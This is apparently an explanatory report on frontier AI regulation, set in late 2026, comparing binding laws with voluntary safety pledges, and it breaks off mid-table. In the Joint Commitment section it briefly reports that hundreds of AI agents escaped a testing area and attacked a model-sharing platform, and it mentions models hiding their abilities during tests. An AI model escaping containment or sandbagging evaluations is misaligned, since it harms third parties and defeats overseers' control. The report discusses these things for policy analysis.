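# Uneven AI Regulation and Voluntary Safety Commitments

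## Which AI safety duties are law and which are promises

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments fear that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, help someone attack critical computer systems, or escape its developer's control. Since 2023 they have responded with laws, safety promises collected from the companies, and orders and requests to individual companies. The European Union has a binding AI Act. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own, while the White House has relied mostly on companies' promises.

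The debate over this arrangement is mainly about whether regulators treat AI developers differently without good reason, and whether voluntary safety commitments can replace binding rules. Answering either question requires knowing which duties a court or regulator could enforce, and the titles of the documents are a poor guide to that. For example, companies are free to refuse to comply with the main executive order on frontier models, but a safety policy on a company's own website can expose it to a fine in California.

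### Promises, rules and the forms in between

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct, in a document that attaches no penalty to breaking it. A binding rule is a duty that a statute, regulation or lawful order imposes, with a legal penalty for breach. A company that breaks either one can lose customers, staff or the goodwill of officials. Breaking a binding rule can also lead to a fine, and a company cannot choose to withdraw from the rule.

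The early pledges were only promises. In July 2023 the Biden White House secured commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before public release, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed, followed in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, places the Seoul text among the two lightest and suggests this is because it was negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

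Some commitments fall between a promise and a rule, because the law can make a promise enforceable after a company has written it. Safety frameworks are the clearest case. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Companies first wrote them voluntarily. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Consumer law may offer another way to enforce promises. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* discusses the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could punish companies that fail to honour their public commitments.

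The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers, and the accompanying Code of Practice describes steps they can take to show that they meet those duties. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it can choose another way to show that it complies with the Act, but it must persuade the European Commission that its method is adequate.

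Some requests are voluntary on paper but come from a government with powers in reserve. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement, and Levi and colleagues find no penalty in it for a company that declines. But they warn that such a company could be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts and getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

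The US government can also impose binding restrictions. According to CSIS, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such directives are Commerce Department orders that restrict the transfer of a technology to foreign persons, including those inside the United States. A developer that receives a voluntary request from the same government has that precedent to consider.

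### The main instruments in December 2026

The table covers the instruments that matter most to frontier developers. New York's governor has signed the RAISE Act, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Whom it covers | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Biden White House, with the companies | Leading developers that made the promises | None |
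| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul AI summit | 20 AI companies | None |
| Company safety frameworks | From 2023 | Each company | The company itself | None in the document; California can fine large developers that break theirs |
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | European Union | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with safety duties mostly above 10²⁵ training operations | Fines; the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
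| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025 | European Commission | Companies that choose to sign | None for declining; the Act's penalties apply either way |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 | State of California | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in effect from 1 January 2027 | State of New York | As in California | Similar to California's |
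| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | President Trump | Federal agencies; developers may take part | None for developers |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | White House and the companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | No one formally | None |

Training operations are the arithmetic steps used to produce a model, and lawmakers use their number as a rough proxy for capability. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which applies from January 2027 and requires outside audits starting a year later.

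The promises and the laws differ more in enforcement than in content. CSIS found the same four measures across the texts it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. State proposals that mirrored what companies already did became law, while heavier ones failed. A developer in California may therefore do much the same things under SB 53 that it promised in Seoul, but the state can now fine it if it stops.

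The Joint Commitment is the promise that most resembles a rule. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it, and it provides for internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, allows for the same steps to be put into law later. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the first steps, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are still voluntary commitments. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds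 that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest document in the table is also the loosest. In September 2026, King Charles III invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic dialogue, ran confidential talks through the autumn and published the result on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

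Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings of the Machina Carta. Under these principles, AI is an essential engine of human progress, and prudence at the frontier is common sense. AI must serve people and the environment, power should not go unaccountable, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. It can and should expand both fulfilling work and education for the young and the disadvantaged.

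One passage of the principles, as Thesis9 describes it, would let anyone ask a person to review a high-stakes decision in which AI played a part, in fields such as health, justice, education or security. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line on liability: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Another passage concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. Such limits will require an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), so under the principles themselves, the gravest dangers call for government action.

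Who has promised what under the Dumfries House Principles on AI is less clear than the headlines suggested. LaCasse refers to signatories but says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) is the better guide, since the foundation ran the talks. It names participants but lists no signatories, and it disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system. OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, which puts his company on record to some degree, but sending someone to a reception does not commit a company to any future conduct. As Thesis9 points out, the principles have no penalties and no body to check compliance, so in practice they serve as a text that critics and officials can quote back at the companies.

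LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the King told his guests the principles could never be the final word. Any binding version would have to be made separately. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

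### Why companies end up with different duties

There are so many laws and voluntary commitments that no two developers have quite the same duties. These differences have separate causes, which people who complain of unfair treatment often fail to distinguish.

Unequal coverage occurs when a rule itself treats companies differently, through thresholds or exemptions. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, one with annual revenue of $600 million and the other with $400 million. The models may be equally dangerous, but most of SB 53's duties apply only to the company with the higher revenue. People can dispute where the legislature set the revenue threshold, but no official has singled out either company.

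Selective enforcement means that an official applies a rule or power to one company and not to another whose relevant conduct is the same. The June export control directive raised this question because it covered one company's models. Whether it was selective depends on whether a rival offered a comparable model under comparable safeguards. In Europe, the line between what a rule covers and how it is enforced is blurred, because the AI Office can exempt a model above the compute threshold or include one below it.

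Participation in voluntary schemes is uneven. Meta stayed out of the EU Code but signed the Joint Commitment. Microsoft and Amazon joined the Dumfries House talks but are not among the Joint Commitment's six companies. According to CSIS, by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. CSIS's account does not mention Meta. A company missing from such a list may have declined or may never have been asked, and the government is responsible only in the second case.

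### When a difference is uneven treatment

Uneven treatment by an authority means that two companies' relevant conduct and risk are alike, the authority knew of both, and the outcomes differ.

Whether two models are alike is the hardest part to establish from outside. Under Executive Order 14409, the tests that decide which models count are classified, so the public cannot readily check whether two models of similar ability got the same result. Similar names or marketing are weak evidence of likeness. Two models may also have the same benchmark score while one has far weaker safeguards against misuse.

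It matters which breaches an agency knew about, because an agency that penalises the only one it has found has favoured nobody. In frontier AI, regulators depend heavily on developers to report their own incidents, so a company that keeps quiet may escape penalties while one that reports promptly draws attention to itself. Audits and protection for whistleblowers are the natural remedies for this failure of detection.

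Even where the test is met, the authority may have a good reason for the difference. A reason is legitimate when it relates to the danger or conduct that the rule addresses and the authority would apply it to any other company in the same position. One company may have broken the rule before, or hidden its breach while its rival reported and fixed its own. The law may have taken effect between the two events, or the evidence may be much stronger in one case than in the other. A small agency can defend starting with the largest developers if it states its order of priorities and follows it. Size can also justify a lighter duty where compliance costs would put a small firm out of business, although the firm's model may be just as dangerous.

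An official's irritation at a company's public criticism does not justify treating companies differently, and neither does a donation or a rival's lobbying. Sometimes the authority gives no reason for the difference. That is grounds for pressing it to explain, but it does not prove bias.

### Three positions

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that public promises, checked by outside auditors, can keep up with a technology that changes faster than statutes do. Supporters of binding rules argue that companies should not set the limits on their own products. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument on the day of the palace reception. Infobae reports that he welcomed the principles but said companies could not go on deciding alone. Others want to limit both official discretion and industry influence. They distrust officials with loosely defined powers and large companies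 that shape rules to suit themselves, a practice economists call regulatory capture.

The Cato Institute praises the Joint Commitment for its flexibility, but complains in the same article that it leaves companies unsure when and on what grounds the government may step in.

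## The case for relying on voluntary commitments

The White House and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, want AI companies to police their own frontier models, with existing law used against companies that do harm. The Cato Institute supports that approach with some reservations. Advocates of independent industry self-regulation agree that companies' own standards can do much to make frontier models safe, but they want a separate body to check the companies. The main document on this side is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026.

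### The Joint Commitment

Sundar Pichai signed the one-page accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

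Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, under which each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
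2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

The auditor's job is narrow. Suppose a company asks its model fifty questions to test whether it will help with chemical weapons. The auditor can confirm that the company asked the questions and acted on the answers, but the text does not require the auditor to judge whether fifty questions were enough.

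The clause on hacking followed a series of accidents. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing area in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

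Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Outlook India explains that a company that ignores it faces only political and reputational pressure. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, thinks the wording is too weak even for a promise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that a government lawyer would strike out the phrase "we believe each company should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken it. He notes that the companies say only that they "will" meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

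The accord ends more firmly than Martin's example suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its closing line, which says the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The clause on later legislation comes just before that line: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

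### What the signatories have done since September

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended for Musk's side. The White House then published a timetable, CNA reports. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for setting up its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

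These dates partly answer Martin, because in January anyone can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor and the answer will be yes or no. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will need. The standards are also internal to each company, so there may be six different sets.

So far the companies have mostly agreed on deadlines. CNA's report names no auditor or committee members. Many developers already had internal safety teams, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the outside auditor and the board committee are the parts most likely to change anything. The firm also describes a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October and gave 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The force's report is due around the companies' second deadline and would be a good place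 to record which companies met the first.

### Companies know the technology better than officials

Trump told reporters after the meeting that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies run the training, keep the test results and often work with more advanced models than the public has seen. An official who writes safeguards without this information may require a test that the company's engineers know is useless.

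This is a good reason to trust companies' expertise, but it is a reason to rely on their promises only if they will act on the dangers they find even when doing so is expensive. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An engineer may know that a model is unsafe while the executive who sets the release date has strong reasons to hope that it is safe.

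Supporters can reply that the outside auditor and the board committee exist for this situation. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares them to the independent testing that banks and public companies already use, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work.

The reply is sound, but accepting it means dropping part of the original argument. If an outside auditor can learn enough to judge a company's controls, the auditor can also report to the government. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but said they should answer to a federal agency, not to the company's leaders. The companies' superior knowledge is a reason to put people with technical skill and access to the models in charge of the checking, but it doesn't determine whom those people should report to.

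### A pledge can change faster than a statute

The companies agreed on dates a little over two months after the text was signed. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it, not counting the time the legislature spent writing it. Congress is slower still. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive".

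Being able to change voluntary commitments quickly helps only if companies tighten them as the dangers grow. Companies can loosen them just as quickly, without anyone's permission, and have an obvious incentive to do so when a rival is about to release a better model. Whether they have done so requires a separate look at the record.

A defender of pledges would answer that customers, staff and journalists will notice if a company backs away from its pledge. That is true of published promises, but the Joint Commitment does not require companies to publish their controls or their auditors' findings, so a company could weaken a control without anyone outside knowing.

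Legislatures have also written laws that go out of date less quickly. California's SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its safety framework contains and revise it later. The argument that laws change too slowly is therefore strong against a statute that lists particular tests, but much weaker against one like California's.

### Early legal standards may fix the wrong practice

Even a very fast legislature would have to decide what to require, and the science of testing frontier models is young. A test that looks sensible in 2026 could miss the most dangerous behaviour, yet the law would still require companies to spend money on it. The Joint Commitment avoids this by leaving the method open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The six companies can each try a different approach, compare them at their regular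 meetings and keep what works. The Cato Institute likes the arrangement partly because companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one.

People can learn from these experiments, though, only if the results are comparable. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, criticized the text for not defining "alignment" (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) or "robust internal controls" and for not proposing a way to measure either. If Google and xAI each define a robust control for themselves, both can pass their audits without anyone knowing which is safer.

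Supporters can argue that definitions should come after a period of trial, and that the January deadline for minimum standards is a start. This is reasonable for methods still in dispute, such as those for detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. It is less persuasive for settled practices. A legislature would need little guesswork to require the publication of safety frameworks, for example, because that is one of the four measures CSIS found across the texts it compared.

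### Licensing would slow American companies

Trump has argued that the United States should not "stifle" AI with regulation while the country is trying to keep its lead. Under a licensing system, a company could not release a model until the government approved it, so a foreign developer that did not have to wait could release first and win the customers. The delay would hurt the company most if approval took months, since a model can lose much of its commercial value in that time.

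The case depends on foreign rivals being close enough behind for such a delay to matter. It also depends on the alternative to a pledge being licensing, which is the easiest part to dispute. SB 53 is a binding rule, but no company needs California's permission to release a model. Some of the companies that regulation would supposedly hold back have also asked for it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails.

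A legal duty to pass an audit is in practice a licensing requirement if the company cannot release its model until the auditor approves it. Under a voluntary scheme, the company can release the model while it fixes a minor fault, and hold it back for a major one.

But the government can restrict AI models even without a licensing law. In June it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and the Cato Institute worries that officials could use the same power to punish companies that fall short of the Joint Commitment. A company might reasonably prefer a licence with published criteria and a deadline to an order issued without warning.

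### Failure costs a company money

Aalok Mehta, who directs AI projects at CSIS and used to work on AI policy at Google, thinks the companies' biggest incentive is that they want people to use their products. In an interview in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he said that people will be more comfortable using them if they trust the company. The companies have yet to win many people's trust. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Outlook India, 73 per cent of people worried that the companies were doing too little to stop AI from causing serious harm.

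Investors and insurers can add to the pressure. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and an insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Sacks argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. The best evidence for relying on voluntary commitments came in the week of the White House meeting, when OpenAI said it would withhold its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, although no regulator had ordered it to.

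These pressures work only if outsiders find out about failures and the losses fall on the company that caused them. The losses often fall on someone else. The July attack, for example, targeted Hugging Face, which may not matter much to a customer choosing between chatbots. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that companies are racing each other while the public bears the costs.

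Martin writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that moving money to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on making the model more capable. Anthropic talks about safety more than most AI companies, but it needs to sell because it had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. A legal non-profit and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the prospect of such claims should make other developers more careful. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that these laws apply only after the damage. That may be good enough for a stolen database, since the company can pay for what was lost, but no award would undo the harm of a biological attack, and the damages could exceed everything the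 company owns.

### Shared practice can later become law

Zuckerberg told reporters that the Joint Commitment was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. On this view, voluntary work leads to good law because companies try out controls, auditors learn to check them, and legislators then require what has worked.

California has already made safety frameworks, which began as voluntary commitments, a legal requirement. Voluntary standards can also acquire legal weight without a new statute. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's normal standard of care, which would then apply even to a new company that had never signed. It adds that this would take time, because somebody would have to bring a case.

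Critics suspect that the promise is meant to replace a law rather than prepare for one. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, summarised the companies' side of the agreement as "We agree not to be regulated." Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and Mehta sees no plan to turn the commitments into law soon. The codification clause sets no date or triggering event.

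But the pledge has not stopped legislators who wanted to act. Crowell & Moring note that California enacted laws in October to set up a validation process for AI auditors, and that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act contains many of the same ideas as the Joint Commitment. Companies that have already hired auditors will also find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impossible. The argument works where a legislature is willing to follow with legislation, which Congress has not yet done.

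### Self-regulation with an independent body

Many of these objections concern companies checking themselves, and some supporters of voluntary standards share them. BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for several industries, set out a more demanding approach in June, before the Joint Commitment existed. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes between letting officials look at an AI model and being accountable for it. Accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to check a company's conduct against its promises. The distinction is useful, although the organisation has an interest in the idea because it runs such schemes.

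In a full version of this model, the companies would fund a body they did not control. It would publish its standards, send in evaluators, report what they found and penalise members that fell short, for instance by withdrawing a certificate that customers or insurers relied on. Joining could remain voluntary, and companies would join because doing business without the certificate would be harder.

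The difficult part is keeping the body independent of the companies that fund it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to the bodies that write corporate climate standards, offers a test that would suit AI equally well. The body should disclose its funding and any conditions attached to it. No single interest group should dominate its decisions, and industry should have no part in choosing the members who represent everyone else. The letter's signatories support voluntary standards but say that such standards cannot replace well-enforced law.

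The Joint Commitment has one of the features of this model in full, at most, and the beginnings of another.

| Feature of independent self-regulation | What the Joint Commitment has |
|---|---|
| A body separate from the companies | None; the signatories meet among themselves |
| Public standards | A promise to meet and establish standards, with no promise to publish them |
| Independent evaluation | An outside auditor for each company, with no rule on who selects it or what standards it applies |
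| Public findings | None; reports go to a committee of the company's own board |
| Members from outside the industry | None |
| Sanctions | None |

The signatories could use their regular meetings to build the missing parts, but competition law is an obstacle. Rivals that agree on how to develop their products risk an antitrust suit, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that the companies can work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a hint that federal enforcers would not act against the companies, but a hint would not protect them from private plaintiffs. A self-regulatory body with real sanctions would probably need Congress to pass a law first.

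## The case for binding rules

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who has also consulted for Anthropic, helped write the White House pledge of July 2023. Quoted in Sanger (2026), he says its authors already knew that voluntary pledges alone "would not be enough", which is why President Biden followed it with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Buchanan thinks the need for federal action is even clearer now that the models are much more capable.

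Many people with different interests agree with him. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman with her own bill on frontier models, says "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Two months after signing the Joint Commitment, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Sanger points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to build the models it will run.

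### Competition punishes the careful company

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

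Competition also affects what companies are willing to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

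Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model was not dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a company can weaken a promise without rewording it, by being a little too lenient when it tests its own model.

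### An illustrative example with two firms

A simple example shows why two companies might both break a promise that both would like to see kept. Firms A and B have each promised to run a costly safety test before releasing a model. Each must decide whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented profits for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
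|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gets 1 more by breaking its promise, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms break their promises and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

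Now suppose a law makes the test compulsory. The expected penalty for skipping it is the chance that the regulator detects the breach multiplied by the fine. Since breaking the promise earns a firm an extra 1, it does better by keeping the promise once the expected penalty exceeds 1. With a fine of 15 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.5. Both firms keep their promises, pay no fines and get 3 each. They are better off than without the law, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

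The result changes if the regulator watches one firm more closely than the other. If the fine stays at 15 and the chance of detecting a breach stays at 10 per cent for A but is only 2 per cent for B, the expected penalty is still 1.5 for A but only 0.3 for B. Breaking its promise would earn either firm an extra 1, so A keeps its promise and B breaks it. A ends up with 1, and B with 4 − 0.3 = 3.7.

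Firm A would have been better off with no law, under which it got 2. The public has one careful firm instead of none, but that firm is losing business to the careless one. A binding rule therefore solves the problem only if the expected penalty is high enough to deter every serious competitor from being careless.

The most important assumption is that breaking the promise earns a firm an extra 1. This means the firm gains more from an early release than it expects to lose through accidents, lawsuits and departing customers. The firm would run the test even without a law if an accident would cost it enough. The example also assumes that firms care only about profit and choose only once.

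The size of the fine matters too. Suppose skipping a test is worth $100 million to a company and the regulator detects one breach in ten. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the company, a thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

AI companies release models repeatedly, which can make promises hold without a law. Suppose each firm keeps its promise until the other breaks its own, then never keeps it again. A firm that breaks its promise gains 1 now but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at a fraction *w* of the previous round's, its future loss is worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, or *w*/(1 − *w*). This loss is more than 1 whenever *w* is more than one half, so a reasonably patient firm would keep its promise.

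Reputation works much like a fine. If a breach has a 50 per cent chance of becoming public and would cost the firm 3 in lost business, the expected cost is 1.5. Keeping a promise can also bring rewards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's account of asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

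Some evidence suggests that companies will accept setbacks voluntarily. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so real companies differ somewhat from firms A and B. But an open-ended halt, which Anthropic no longer promises, would set a leading company back much more than a delay of several weeks.

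Both mechanisms also depend on rivals or customers noticing the breach. Companies may also be too impatient for them to work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, compared the coming acceleration in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race has little reason to care about its profits in later rounds. In the repeated example, one firm punishes the other's breach by stopping its own safety work too, so the public bears much of the harm.

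### A promise does not cover companies that never made it

Amodei's main argument is that a single company that breaks ranks can endanger everyone. He made it in an essay on 30 November, even though he thinks most frontier companies could operate safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A pledge places no duty on companies that haven't signed it, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any sufficiently large developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

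A state would still find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American office. It also could not recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, after people had copied it. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with strict controls on sending chips to China, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against the theft of models. That could slow foreign rivals, but it would not make them run the tests that American law required.

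Even companies that sign voluntary commitments can rewrite them. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". If Congress had written Anthropic's pause commitment into law, the company would have had to persuade Congress to remove it.

### Officials need the power to inspect and to stop a model

Under a voluntary scheme, officials see only what the company agrees to show them. In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, Adjei writes that the UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the most powerful models, but largely by invitation. Private evaluators have the same difficulty. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in, but thinks neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised. Even a company with no safety failures to hide has a reason to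 limit access, because it has trade secrets to protect.

An evaluator who is given access may still be unable to change anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). If an auditor discovers the day before a release that a model will help users attack a power grid, the auditor can tell the company's board under the Joint Commitment, but the board can still release the model.

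Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the National Security Agency to examine such models before release. He argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which would give the agency 30 days to test a model, with an option for 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline.

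### The main proposals

Amodei's plan is the most detailed from the head of a frontier company. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would have to examine the models, and other evaluators would work inside the companies.

Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Finally, he wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

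Three proposals in Congress have much in common. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since been rewriting it. Jacobs is working on the SAFE AI Act with the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer. The third is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

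| Proposal | Power to inspect | Power to block | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory testing; evaluators inside companies with "roughly employee-like access" | Government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk | An essay, with no bill text |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations review developers | As introduced, Commerce could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; under revision |
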